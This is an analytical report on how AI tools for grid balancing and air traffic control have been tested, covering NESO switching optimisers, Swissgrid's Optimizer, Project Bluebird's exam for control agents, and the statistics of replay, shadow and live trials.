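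A single street shows why the devices need coordination. Suppose 60 cars each need two hours on a 7-kilowatt charger, and the local transformer has 120 kilowatts to spare. If a cheap tariff starts them all at midnight, they draw 420 kilowatts. If each car starts at a random time over ten hours, they draw an average of 84 kilowatts in the middle of the night, but about 4% of the time 18 or more cars will be charging at once, which is too many for the transformer.

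A queue that lets 17 cars charge at a time would prevent the overload and finish within eight hours, without any learning. Multi-agent reinforcement learning would have to outperform that queue, and it might do so when drivers leave at different times, heat pumps share the transformer, and nobody knows exactly how cold the night will be. The test problems of increasing size and complexity planned in SAGEflex could show at what point the simple methods stop working.

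*ARIA SAGEflex*, a page by PSAL Oxford, the laboratory that led the project, lists two results from 2026. One is GradMAP, a learning method for coordinating large numbers of devices while allowing for network limits and uncertainty. The other uses reinforcement learning to help AI data centres respond to changes in grid frequency by limiting the power of their processors. For example, a data centre that normally draws 100 MW could cut its demand by 20 MW by lowering its limit by a fifth.

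The page gives no savings or failure rates for either method and lists no certificate among the results. The data-centre method would also face strong competition from batteries, which already provide frequency response. NESO reports that more batteries entered this market during 2025–26 and pushed prices down. The data centre would have to offer the service more cheaply than batteries, even after including the cost of delaying its computing work.

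### Switching optimisers in use

Several control rooms already use software to find switching plans. NESO studied these tools with the consultancy EY, the research institute EPRI and Imperial College London. They interviewed nine grid operators and six software suppliers and found tools that were partly developed and operational at 13 operators. In most cases a support team runs the software and advises the control room. They found no tool that was fully built into an operator's other systems.

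Most of these tools first use a simplified power-flow calculation that ignores voltage. It is typically within 1–2% of the full calculation, but the error can reach about 25%. If the simplified calculation puts a line at 94% of its limit, the true figure is probably below 96% but could be above 117%. The tools therefore check the best plans with the full calculation, which takes about 18 times as long on a network of NESO's size. No tool in the study could automatically handle overheating, voltage and stability together at full scale and with enough accuracy.

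The saving of up to $100 million that NESO highlights comes from one supplier's tool in North America. The study also reports that the tool increased reliability, but it gives no figure for this and does not state the baseline or period for the saving. For an operator with congestion costs of $1 billion a year, $100 million would be 10% of those costs if saved in one year, but only 1% if saved over ten years.

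In Britain, NESO's engineers usually make one switching change at a time and occasionally two. The study estimates that considering two or three together could save another 1–3% of balancing costs, which were £2,506 million in 2023/24. That would be up to £75 million a year. Even a 1% saving, about £25 million, would cover the cost of a basic commercial service, which is £1 million to £5 million a year by the study's estimate. Full automation would need an investment of £50 million to £100 million. University researchers have estimated savings of up to 50% of congestion costs, but their plans require too many simultaneous switching actions for an operator to carry out.

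Switching optimisers often use a separate copy of the network model, which can differ from the one in the control room. People have the same problem. In January 2026, NESO postponed a planned outage because its planners and its control room had calculated very different limits for the same part of the grid. The equipment also changes. The corroded joint in the earlier two-line example was invented, but NESO recorded nine overheating joints on the British grid in March 2026. Each one would need to be added to an optimiser's model as soon as an engineer knew about it.

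Very little of the benefit so far appears to come from machine learning. Only a handful of operators have started to use it for switching, and the study describes their work as early but promising. A trained neural network can suggest a plan almost instantly, but it may become less accurate when a line is added to the grid or the incoming data contain errors. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* (Holzhueter, Lytaev and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to compare neural networks with a fast conventional program that the grid operators 50Hertz and TenneT built. This comparison would show what machine learning adds, at least to calculation speed.

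NESO plans to have a first version of the tool ready by March 2028. It would cover only overheating, and a support team would run it. The complete tool would follow in 2036.

### Swissgrid's Optimizer

The Optimizer, a tool used by the Swiss operator Swissgrid, has gone further than any of these because it now acts without waiting for approval. Swissgrid has to buy energy at short notice when generation and consumption differ from their schedules. Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* gives the company's account of how it automated these purchases. The Optimizer predicts how much energy the grid will soon need, chooses the cheapest offers and activates them.

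The prediction matters because energy can be cheaper if Swissgrid buys it early. Suppose the grid may be short of 200 MW for an hour. Energy ordered 15 minutes ahead costs €100 per MWh, while energy for immediate delivery costs €160. Ordering early saves €12,000 if the shortage occurs. If it doesn't, and Swissgrid can recover only €40 per MWh, it loses €12,000. The average gain from ordering early is €2,400 with a forecast that is right 60% of the time, and €7,200 with one that is right 80% of the time. Once Swissgrid has decided how much to buy, it can choose the cheapest offers mostly by sorting them by price.

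The Optimizer began as several master's theses and first entered the control room as a recommendation tool. Operators hardly used it, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help, and their work led the control room to use the tool more of the time. The company then automated the tool and put that version into operation between January and May 2025. Operators still check its results regularly.

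Swissgrid aimed to get the usage rate as high as possible, which makes sense for a tool already known to be better than the operators. But a usage rate, like an acceptance rate, is poor evidence that the tool is better. Because interns were helping, the rate also partly measured how much extra labour Swissgrid provided.

Steiner says the Optimizer reduces costs and relieves operators of routine work, but he gives no figures for savings, usage or failures. Swissgrid could fairly easily compare it with the old procedure. It could take the offers and forecasts from past days, calculate what operators would have bought under the old procedure, and compare both those purchases and the Optimizer's with the cheapest purchases possible in hindsight. To see what the AI contributes, Swissgrid could also test a simple rule that assumes the current imbalance will last another 15 minutes.

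The Optimizer is still the best evidence here that a grid operator will trust an AI tool with routine decisions. Its task is much easier to hand over than managing congestion after a fault, because an ordinary mistake probably wastes some money and the operators can correct it with another purchase.

### Performance and robustness together

Only the winner of the 2022 contest has published figures that show a gain in both cost and survival. In a simulator, it scored 82% against 75% for an optimiser that couldn't use switches, which is good evidence that switching and redispatch work better together. A small share of its switching actions became dangerous when the wind forecast was wrong. The result doesn't meet ARIA's requirement, because nobody gave a staffed control room the same scenarios.

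There is better evidence that real control rooms use these tools than that the tools improve operations. The North American supplier's tool may have improved both cost and reliability, but this can't be checked without a baseline. NESO's dispatch improved while the frequency remained steady, although the record doesn't show how the new platform would perform in a severe fault. Much of that improvement probably came from ordinary software that could instruct more batteries, so it is also weak evidence for AI.

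Optimisation appears to account for most of the gains from switching. Learning probably helps most with forecasts, as in Swissgrid's tool, and with speeding up slow calculations. Forecasting is much easier to test than emergency control, because there is a new result every half-hour, or about 17,500 a year. NESO's average error in forecasting demand a day ahead was 682 MW in 2025–26, worse than the previous five-year average of 628 MW, and solar power was the largest cause. A better solar forecast would reduce these errors, so it might be the quickest way for AI to improve both performance and robustness, provided the operator didn't use the whole gain to cut its reserve.

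## Air traffic control: what tests have shown

Swissgrid lets a program buy energy without human approval, but in every air traffic control centre, controllers still work out each clearance themselves. Researchers have been trying to automate this task for more than fifty years. According to Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, today's tools predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts but don't suggest how to resolve them.

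### The existing operation

NATS, the company that runs en-route control over the United Kingdom, handles up to 8,000 aircraft a day. It expects jet traffic to grow by 2% a year, which would increase it by almost half in twenty years. Its London Area Control Centre has 32 basic sectors, which staff combine into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on traffic.

Delay is the usual measure of performance. Limits on en-route airspace delayed European flights by an average of about two minutes each in 2024, according to Eurocontrol. Some of the worst disruption has little to do with how well controllers choose clearances. In September 2026, a fault at NATS's Prestwick centre led to at least 227 cancellations in the UK (*UK Air Traffic Control Hit by Second Fault in Two Weeks*, IBTimes UK, 2026). A tool that chose better clearances would probably have prevented few of these cancellations, and it might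 have stopped working too if it relied on the same equipment.

Safety figures are harder to use as a baseline, because the required separation depends on the airspace and on who is responsible for maintaining it. The US National Transportation Safety Board counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near Washington's Reagan airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. Many of these probably broke no rule, because the helicopter pilots had agreed to keep the airliners in sight, so a count of formal losses of separation would have left out much of the danger. In January 2025 an airliner and a helicopter collided near the airport, killing 67 people.

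### A twin of London's airspace

The most thorough tests of AI on this task come from Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. Early on, NATS promised the world's first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. The results published so far come from simulated traffic, for which the project first had to build a simulator.

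*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin, which is a simulator built from one real system's data and checked against that data. The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar positions about every six seconds and the clearances that controllers issued. A researcher chooses one or more sectors for an AI agent to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths until they come under the agent's control, when the twin starts to simulate them.

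The twin also reproduces some of the uncertainty a controller faces. The agent receives a wind forecast but not the true wind that the simulated aircraft fly through. A simple program acts as the pilots and can delay their response to a clearance. Aircraft of the same type also perform differently. BADA, Eurocontrol's standard performance model, predicts a single climb or descent for each type. The Bluebird team replaced its fixed values for speed, thrust and drag with values that vary as they do in recorded flights. The team kept BADA's energy equations, so a simulated aircraft can't climb faster than its engines allow.

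Pepper and colleagues tested this model's most likely prediction on a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. But an error of 566 feet a minute, sustained for two minutes, would still put the predicted altitude off by more than the minimum vertical separation. It would therefore be risky for an agent to rely on a single predicted path, even with the better model.

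The team used a different method to check the twin for the exam that its agents would take. Trainee controllers at NATS's college had already done the same exercises on the college's simulator. The researchers fed the trainees' clearances into the twin and measured how far each aircraft strayed from the path recorded at the college.

| Exam exercise | Trainee runs | Aircraft within tolerance | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
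|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The tolerance was 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically, half the minimum separation in each direction. If two aircraft were both within tolerance, the error in the separation between them could still be as large as the minimum itself, but the average errors are so small that this would seldom happen. Carvell and colleagues also checked by hand that the aircraft outside the tolerance had not created or removed a conflict.

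These figures show that the agents took almost the same exam as the trainees. They are much weaker evidence about real flights, because they compare two simulators. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence that someone relying on the twin would need, but does not yet claim that the twin has been assured for its intended use. The twin still simplifies the busy lower airspace around London's airports, and researchers have to set up emergencies such as radio failures by hand.

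### An exam for trainee controllers

New controllers at NATS begin with a five-month course called Area Basic. They study theory and practise on about 30 simulator exercises of increasing difficulty, all in a fictional sector named Medway. Project Bluebird turned this course into Machine Basic Training, an exam for AI agents.

The course has 39 objectives that instructors assess through practical work. Over a year, the researchers held 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which behaviours a machine must show. They kept those related to safety, controlling, planning and coordination (handing aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height). They left out communication and human factors, such as how a student copes with mistakes.

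The exam is easier for an agent in several ways. The agent sends clearances as data, so it never has to speak clearly or notice when a pilot has misheard. It can instruct several aircraft at once, whereas a controller must instruct them one at a time over a single radio channel. The handover agreements are already in place. The rules also allow the researchers to switch off the wind for an agent that can't handle it.

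Agents can practise on the course's training exercises without limit, but the researchers keep the three exam exercises hidden. An instructor watches each 30-minute exam exercise and grades each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", with written reasons. A separate assessor then reads the reports and rates each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark, so a small error may be forgiven if it is isolated, but usually not if it is repeated. An agent must be rated satisfactory in every competency to pass.

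An exam that depends on judgement is useful only if the judges broadly agree. Carvell and colleagues therefore asked instructors to grade 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents, with at least seven instructors grading each run independently. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the instructors rank the runs in the same order and close to 0 if a large group ranks them at random. They also reported Spearman's rho, the correlation between two instructors' rankings, averaged over all the pairs. For m instructors who grade the same runs, the two measures are related:

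mean rho = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

With seven instructors, the reported W of 0.64 implies a mean rho of 0.58, close to the reported 0.59. Random grades would give a W of about 0.14 and a rho of about zero, so the instructors agreed more than chance would explain. They were as consistent when grading machines as when grading trainees.

With a correlation of 0.59, a single grade can still depend partly on luck. By a standard formula for combining judges, the average grades of two separate groups of three instructors would correlate at about 0.81. Deciding between two close competitors would therefore require several instructors to grade each run.

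Two agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that the researchers drew from training materials and interviews with controllers. It first deals with conflicts, then tries to shorten routes and bring aircraft to their cruising heights sooner. Falcon represents each aircraft's plan as a list of points and heights. It generates many variations, keeps the best and searches again around them for efficient plans that meet its safety and handover conditions. The developers revised Hawk after reading the reports, and it took the exam again in August.

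| Agent and exam date | Rated satisfactory | Rated unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

The written reports helped the developers improve Hawk. In January, Hawk failed to bring three aircraft to their agreed exit heights, and one missed by so much that it affected two other sectors. The developers gave exit heights higher priority and made Hawk look for conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft left at the right height, and the assessor noted that Hawk was moving aircraft into position well in advance.

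In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, Richard Cannon, who leads the project at NATS, gave a milder explanation of the first results. One agent could not plan fast enough to keep up with the exam, so the team had limited how far ahead it looked. He thought the design was sound but needed more processing power. This could explain some of the poor planning. It explains the safety grade less convincingly, because Hawk failed to raise that grade even after it had learned to plan ahead. Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a pass. It was close by the number of competencies, but it still lacked safety, which is the main reason for having controllers.

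### Separation kept and separation ensured

Both agents failed on safety. In Falcon's exercises, the assessor reported no losses of separation (aircraft coming too close to each other) but several situations in which safety "was not ensured". Hawk also kept its aircraft separated throughout, but the assessor counted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation.

Controllers learn to issue clearances that would keep aircraft apart even without further instructions. Suppose an airliner at 30,000 feet needs to climb to 34,000. Another is flying towards it at 32,000 feet, 40 nautical miles away, and the gap is closing by 16 miles a minute. An agent clears the first aircraft to climb straight to 34,000. At 2,000 feet a minute, it reaches that altitude in two minutes, when the two are still 8 miles apart, and it passes 2,000 feet above the other.

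Now suppose the pilot takes a minute to respond and the aircraft is heavy, so it climbs at only 1,500 feet a minute. After two and a half minutes, the climbing aircraft has reached 32,250 feet and the two pass 250 feet apart. The agent issued the same clearance in both cases, but if clearances are judged by counting losses of separation, it would be rated safe in the first case and dangerous in the second.

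A well-trained controller would have cleared the aircraft to 31,000 feet and held it there until the other had passed. The two aircraft would then have stayed 1,000 feet apart no matter how late the pilot responded, even if the radio failed. The drawback is a little over two minutes of level flight.

Separation is kept if the aircraft stay apart on the paths they actually fly. To define when it is ensured, let Ω be the set of all the ways the flights could realistically continue without another instruction. Separation is ensured if:

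∀ ω ∈ Ω: the aircraft stay apart in ω

This has the same form as the guarantee that ARIA wanted from a safeguarded tool, with Ω in place of the family of conditions, and it resembles the N-1 rule for grids. So human controllers already work to an informal version of the standard that the gatekeeper would enforce with proofs.

The difference greatly affects what a short trial can detect. Hawk's six failures came in three exercises totalling 90 minutes of traffic, a rate of four an hour. If, for illustration, one such failure in 50 led to a loss of separation, Hawk would have an 89% chance of getting through all six without one. But in continuous operation at that rate, each sector would have a loss about every 12 hours, and ten sectors running 16 hours a day would have roughly 13 a day. Ordinary traffic would produce fewer, because the exam exercises are full of deliberate conflicts, but the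 rate would still be unacceptable.

A trial should therefore count failures to ensure separation as well as losses of separation. A simulator could do much of this automatically by replaying each clearance with many different winds, climb rates and response times. Bluebird's twin already calculates some indicators of assured safety. The result would depend on which variations the testers included in Ω. For example, few clearances would pass if Ω contained a pilot who ignored every instruction. Choosing the variations raises the same problem as choosing the disturbances in a robustness test.

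Carvell and colleagues give no count of the same failures for licensed controllers, so the exam cannot show whether Hawk's six are many or few by comparison. The 46 trainee runs they used to check the simulator cover the same three exercises, and could provide a baseline if instructors graded them for unensured separation or a program replayed them. Trainees near the end of their first course are well below the level of experienced controllers, but this baseline would be much better than none.

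### Whether a trainee's exam suits a machine

One objection to this exam is that it rewards machines for behaving like people. Falcon lost marks for controlling partly because it tended to use highly optimised paths instead of the orderly, repeatable techniques that the college teaches. If those paths were safe and burned less fuel, an airline might reasonably prefer them.

The objection is partly valid even for safety. Controllers learn to leave large buffers partly because a person watching a dozen aircraft may take a minute to notice that one hasn't started its climb. A program that reads each radar update could notice within about 12 seconds. If two aircraft are closing at 16 miles a minute, the gap between them shrinks by about 3 miles in 12 seconds, compared with 16 miles in a minute. A machine might therefore need less room to correct a problem and could fit more aircraft into the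 same airspace.

But quick detection helps only if the machine can act on it. If the radio has failed or the pilot is busy, the aircraft will continue on its last clearance, and a faster controller has no advantage. The rule about giving no further instructions covers this case, so it applies to machines as much as to people. An exam for machines could fairly allow smaller buffers against slow detection while keeping the full standard for lost communication.

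The case for software that uses controllers' familiar techniques is strongest in decision support. A controller who has a few seconds to approve a clearance can more easily judge one she might have chosen herself. She also has to take over the traffic if the software stops, and orderly traffic is easier to understand. These reasons would matter less if an agent ran a sector without supervision.

The exam may also be too easy for a machine. Instructors can assume that a trainee who passes will recognise an aircraft on fire as an emergency, although no exercise included one. They can't assume this of Hawk, which might handle every exercise well and then do something absurd in a situation its rules don't cover. A human who passes Area Basic still has to complete advanced training before controlling real traffic. A pass would show that an agent, under easier conditions, had reached the level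 of a student after five months. It would be sensible to require a pass before further testing, but a pass would not be a good enough reason to put the agent to work.

### Agents that plan for uncertainty

Kent, De Ath and colleagues designed a third Bluebird agent, Mallard, to address this weakness by simulating every plan before issuing a clearance (*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, 2026). Every few seconds, Mallard draws up the most efficient plan for each aircraft and simulates up to an hour of traffic. It repeats the simulation with different winds, pilots who respond late, and a loss of communication in which aircraft follow their last clearance for 15 minutes.

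If two aircraft come too close in any of these simulations, Mallard takes the earliest conflict and tries a ranked list of remedies that controllers would recognise, such as sending one aircraft lower. It then simulates the whole sector again, because a remedy may create a new conflict with a third aircraft. If that happens, Mallard tries to fix the new conflict too, and goes back to an earlier choice if it can't. It stops after three layers of remedies. With five possible remedies at each layer, the search could need more than 150 rounds of simulation, although Mallard rules out many of them in advance. If nothing works, it sends both aircraft to empty altitudes and calls for a human controller, which Kent and colleagues count as a failure.

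Mallard simplifies the problem by keeping aircraft in fixed lanes. Each route has a parallel lane 3.5 nautical miles on either side of its centre line. If two aircraft meet head-on and each moves to the lane on its own left, they pass 7 nautical miles apart, so the geometry ensures separation whatever the timing.

The design answers the assessor's criticism well, but Kent and colleagues have not yet tested it on the full exam. They have run it on a few basic scenarios and discussed its logic with controllers, who found it broadly familiar. The 15-minute rule may be a drawback in busy airspace, because an aircraft flies about 120 miles in that time and Mallard has to keep the path ahead of it clear. A few chosen simulations also do not amount to a proof that covers every case in Ω. The design does not handle storms that force aircraft out of their lanes.

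Kent and colleagues note that agents that learn by trial and error often make a stream of tiny corrections to heading or speed, which nobody could read out over a radio. Bluebird researchers have responded with a method that combines small actions into one instruction. Six turns of 5 degrees, for example, could become a single turn of 30. The project has trained at least one trial-and-error agent, which *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* uses as a teaching case. However, both rounds of the 2025 exam tested only agents that relied on rules or optimisation.

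Language models have had less demanding tests. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024), Justas Andriuškevičius and Junzi Sun let a language model operate the BlueSky simulator through a set of commands. The best versions resolved all but one of 120 conflicts, some involving four aircraft. Those models are now long out of date, so current ones may well do better. But the score was based on whether the aircraft stayed apart, and Falcon and Hawk also did well on that measure before they failed the exam. Bluebird has used language models for a more modest task, turning written descriptions into new training scenarios.

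Carvell and colleagues say that Eurocontrol's ARGOS, which uses heuristics (practical rules of thumb), has come closest to automating controllers' decisions but is not yet in operation. Deutsche Bahn likewise chose conventional software for its dispatchers. Rules are easier to explain to a regulator, and nobody has yet shown that learned systems in these domains outperform them by enough to outweigh that advantage. Testing ARGOS and Hawk on the same exercises would be informative, because Eurocontrol and NATS built them for similar work.

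### The shadow trial and other live tests

Project Bluebird planned to move from recorded to live traffic in 2026. In the magazine *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta described the plan as a shadow trial, in which an agent would receive live data from the London centre and send its instructions only to simulated copies of the aircraft. The researchers would then compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. Data could flow only out of the operations room, so the agent could not affect a real flight.

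In an earlier trial using recorded flights, an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers directed traffic in the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", but a comparison would need numbers. The controllers found mistakes in the simulator, including a sector with the wrong shape.

By early October 2026 there was no sign of a published result from the live trial, or of an announcement that it had begun. In January, Keane and colleagues still described the trial as an aim and said the team was developing the ability to handle live data. The same month, Pepper and colleagues described a live feed as already available. The trial may have been delayed, or the team may not have published its results yet. No published result shows how a Bluebird agent compares with working controllers on the same traffic.

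NATS (2026) has used the simulator to assess people who applied to become trainee controllers in autumn 2025, a use that needs much less trust. Project Bluebird has also released an open-source version, *BluebirdATC*, which outside researchers can use to test their own agents on similar tasks.

A different British trial, Operation Blue Skies, will change the paths of real aircraft. AI will predict where flights over the North Atlantic would leave contrails, ice clouds that can trap heat, and controllers will ask some pilots to fly slightly higher or lower. The programme costs £5 million, of which the government pays £2.65 million, according to the University of Cambridge's *Operation Blue Skies takes off* (2026). ATC Network's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off* says testing will take place on about 20 to 40 days in each of the next two winters. The AI can advise on live flights this early because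 a wrong prediction wastes only a little fuel and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

### Planning traffic in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also started with a task that leaves separation to people. In September 2026 it began limited use of SMART, a planning tool for the airspace around Washington and its three main airports. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that Air Space Intelligence built it under a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million. The tool combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and staffing, and suggests ways to avoid congestion hours or weeks ahead. FAA staff are supposed to review every suggestion. The agency says the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, but does not claim it will improve safety.

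FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford had made larger claims in May, saying that three companies had built digital twins of American airspace that matched reality at "about a 96% confidence level" (quoted in CAPA's *US FAA Administrator*, 2026). The figure means little unless the FAA states what the twins predicted and how far ahead. A twin that forecast 96% of arrivals to within 15 minutes would be very useful for planning a day's traffic but could not be used to keep two aircraft apart.

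Bedford also estimated that optimised schedules could save about $1 billion a month in crew, fuel and maintenance costs, which would repay the whole contract in less than a month. The estimate assumes that airlines could remove the spare time they now build into their schedules to absorb delays. Suppose a flight takes 120 minutes on average, with a typical variation of 10 minutes. It would be late about 2% of the time if the airline scheduled 140 minutes, and half the time if it scheduled 120. The airline can remove spare time without making more flights late only if the tool makes flight times more predictable. With a typical variation of 5 minutes, scheduling 130 minutes would give the same punctuality as 140 does now. A larger cut could save more money, but flights would be late more often than they are now.

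The FAA has published no measured results for SMART, but it plans to introduce the tool region by region, which could make a good experiment. Delays could be compared between regions with and without the tool during the same months. Comparing delays before and after the launch would be misleading, because unrelated events also cause delays. On launch day, a construction crew cut a fibre cable in New Jersey and the FAA paused flights across the Northeast. Delays also spread between regions, since an aircraft that leaves Washington late arrives late in Chicago. If the tool worked, some of the benefit would therefore appear in regions that didn't have it yet, and the regional comparison would understate the gain.

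## From replay to live trial

A single control room can't compare regions as the FAA can. Only one plan takes effect each evening, so nobody sees what the other would have cost. Researchers can estimate that cost by replaying past days, putting operators in a simulator, running a shadow trial, alternating live periods with and without the tool, or giving the tool limited live authority with a fallback. Replay is the cheapest and safest of these methods, and live authority is the most realistic.

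### Replaying past days

In a replay, the tool receives recorded data and the team notes what it would have done. The team can work through ten winters of data in a weekend without putting anyone at risk, and the record may contain storms that a three-month trial would miss. Replay is an almost complete test of a forecasting tool, because a forecast of tomorrow's demand barely changes that demand, but it is much less reliable for a tool that chooses actions.

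Suppose the grid needed another 50 MW at 6 p.m. The engineer raised plant A from 300 to 350 MW, but the tool would have raised plant B from 200 to 250 MW. All the grid data recorded after that, including line flows and spare capacity, reflect the engineer's choice. If plant A broke down at 7 p.m., the real grid lost 350 MW, but it would have lost only 300 MW under the tool's plan. The recorded fall in frequency is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened under that plan.

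A simple remedy is to return the tool to the recorded state at every step and score each decision separately. This prevents its mistakes from building up, but it can also credit the tool with more than was physically possible. For example, engineers might have kept a 100 MWh battery full from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. in case of a fault. At each step, the tool receives data showing a full battery and recommends discharging it at 50 MW to replace gas at £130 per MWh. Over the four hours, the replay credits the tool with 200 MWh and £26,000 of avoided gas, but the battery would have been empty by 6 p.m. after supplying half that.

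Another approach uses only the evenings when the engineers did exactly what the tool would have done, and compares the cost of those evenings with that of similar ones. This can work for a plan made once a day. But if the engineers make 100 decisions an evening, and each has an independent 90% chance of matching the tool's, all of them will match on about one evening in 38,000 (0.9¹⁰⁰).

### Filling the gap with a simulator

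To follow the tool's choices through a whole evening, the team needs a simulator to calculate what would have happened after plant B increased its output. It then has to run the operators' own decisions through the same simulator and compare the two simulated costs. The operators' recorded costs aren't a fair comparison because they include the effects of late instructions and broken equipment, which a simulator may leave out. For example, if the recorded cost is 100 and the tool's simulated cost is 96, the tool appears to save 4%. But if the operators' decisions cost 95 in the simulator, the tool is slightly worse.

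Simulating both the tool's and the engineers' decisions removes errors that affect them equally from the comparison, but other errors can still reverse the ranking. Suppose the simulator assumes that batteries deliver all the promised energy when they deliver only 90%, and each missing megawatt-hour adds £100 to the bill. If the tool uses batteries much more than the engineers do, the simulator will underestimate the tool's costs by more than theirs.

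| | Engineers | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Battery energy in the plan | 100 MWh | 500 MWh |
| Cost in the simulator | £100,000 | £97,000 |
| Extra cost of missing energy | £1,000 | £5,000 |
| Real cost | £101,000 | £102,000 |

Checking the simulator against the record would probably not reveal the problem. The simulator's error is only 1% on the engineers' plan, because the engineers hardly used batteries. Records can't test a simulator in situations that only the tool would create. The bias is likely to be larger if the tool was also trained in that simulator, because training would reward plans that exploit the simulator's errors.

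Keane and colleagues check Bluebird's digital twin in layers. They compare the prepared data with the real world, the twin's replay with the prepared data, and its predictions with the replay. If a simulated descent goes wrong, these comparisons help them tell whether the data, the twin's simplifications or the prediction caused the error.

Some causes are mundane. A recorded instruction to descend "when ready" may carry the label "descend now", which would make the simulated aircraft descend too early. The team corrects this by using the radar track to measure how long the pilot waited. The twin also treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. It does not yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle until there is room for them, so an agent that used holding well would get no credit for it.

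### Operators in a simulator

A replay also leaves out how operators respond to the tool's advice. In a training simulator, crews with and without the tool can face the same fault at the same minute.

A crew can't do the same exercise twice, because its members would remember the fault, so the team needs two exercises of similar difficulty. Half the crews should use the tool in their first exercise and half in their second. If every crew used the tool second, and crews typically gained 5 points from practice, a useless tool would appear to raise scores by 5 points.

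The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to test scenarios of this kind with Amazon Web Services in its electricity operations centre, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. The AI tools combine machine learning with explicit knowledge of grid physics and could help operators decide, for example, which areas to disconnect during a wildfire. The laboratory wants the tools to support operators without giving them too much information, and a simulator is a good place to measure whether they do.

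Simulator results may not carry over to ordinary shifts. Operators in an exercise expect something to go wrong and know that no real customer will lose power. Two days of exercises also can't show how closely operators will check the tool's advice after a year, or how power station owners will change their prices.

### Shadow trials

A shadow trial runs on live data, so it exposes problems that a replay can hide. Readings arrive late or contain uncorrected errors, and the tool has to finish its calculations in time to be useful. Bluebird's historical data, for instance, include wind fields that meteorologists reconstructed after the event, whereas a live trial would have only forecasts.

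Keane and colleagues list checks for this stage. Software would warn if the live data were too old. It would also alert the agent when the traffic moved outside the conditions for which the twin's predictions can be trusted. The team would compare the live feed with archived data for the same period to find faults in the feed.

The tool's choices still diverge from the real ones, as in a replay. Suppose Bluebird's agent gives the simulated copy of an aircraft a shortcut that saves two minutes. At 8 miles a minute, the copy ends up 16 miles ahead of the real aircraft. The controller in the next sector is making room for the real aircraft, and nobody knows whether she would have accepted it two minutes earlier.

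The traffic entering a sector also depends on who is controlling it. If the real controllers are busy and ask a neighbouring sector to slow the flow, the agent receives the lighter traffic too. It may then appear to cope with a situation it would have made worse, or miss a chance to handle more aircraft than the controllers could.

The team can limit the divergence by moving the copies back to the real positions every ten minutes. But if an agent's clearance would have caused a conflict after twelve minutes, the reset would hide it. The team could score the same traffic with resets every 5, 15 and 60 minutes. If the agent beats the controllers only with the shortest interval, some of its advantage probably comes from resets that remove later problems before they can be scored.

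A shadow trial produces a list of cases where the tool and the operators disagreed. Experienced operators could review a sample of these without knowing which choice was the tool's, which would be an easy way to find its worst mistakes before anyone acts on them. The trial can't measure whether operators would follow the advice, because showing it to them would change the decisions that serve as the baseline.

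### Alternating live periods

The most direct comparison is to let operators use the tool in some periods and not others, and measure the actual cost of the service in each. This avoids having to guess what would have happened on a particular day, but it may take a long time because costs vary for many reasons unrelated to the tool.

In an invented example, balancing a grid costs an average of £8 million a day, with a standard deviation of £3 million. The tool saves 3%, or £0.24 million a day. The team wants 5% significance, meaning that a useless tool would produce a significant difference only 5% of the time. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the real saving. If the days are independent, the number needed in each arm (with the tool, and without it) is:

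n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (3 / 0.24)² = 2,450

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The two arms together would take more than 13 years.

Most of the variation in daily cost comes from things the team can measure, such as wind and demand. The team can match similar days, or calculate what each day should have cost and study the difference from the actual cost. The number of days the trial needs is proportional to the variance that remains.

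| Variance removed by matching | Days in each arm | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,450 | 13.4 years |
| 50% | 1,225 | 6.7 years |
| 80% | 490 | 2.7 years |
| 95% | About 120 | 8 months |

Removing 95% of the variance is ambitious. It would leave a standard deviation of about £0.67 million, or 8% of the average daily cost. NESO's actual benchmark was typically off by £58 million a month, about 22% of the average monthly bill, and daily costs are usually harder to predict than monthly ones. A team would need a much better cost model before it could expect an answer in eight months.

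The model should also use only conditions that the tool can't influence, such as weather. It shouldn't use the amount of congestion, because a good tool reduces it. Matching days by congestion would remove part of the benefit the team is trying to measure.

Effects can also carry over from one period to the next. Suppose the tool saves £240,000 on the day it is used but leaves the grid's batteries empty, which adds £100,000 to the next day's costs. In continuous use it would save £140,000 a day. If it runs on alternate days, each day without the tool starts with empty batteries, so the trial would measure a difference of £340,000, more than twice the saving from continuous use.

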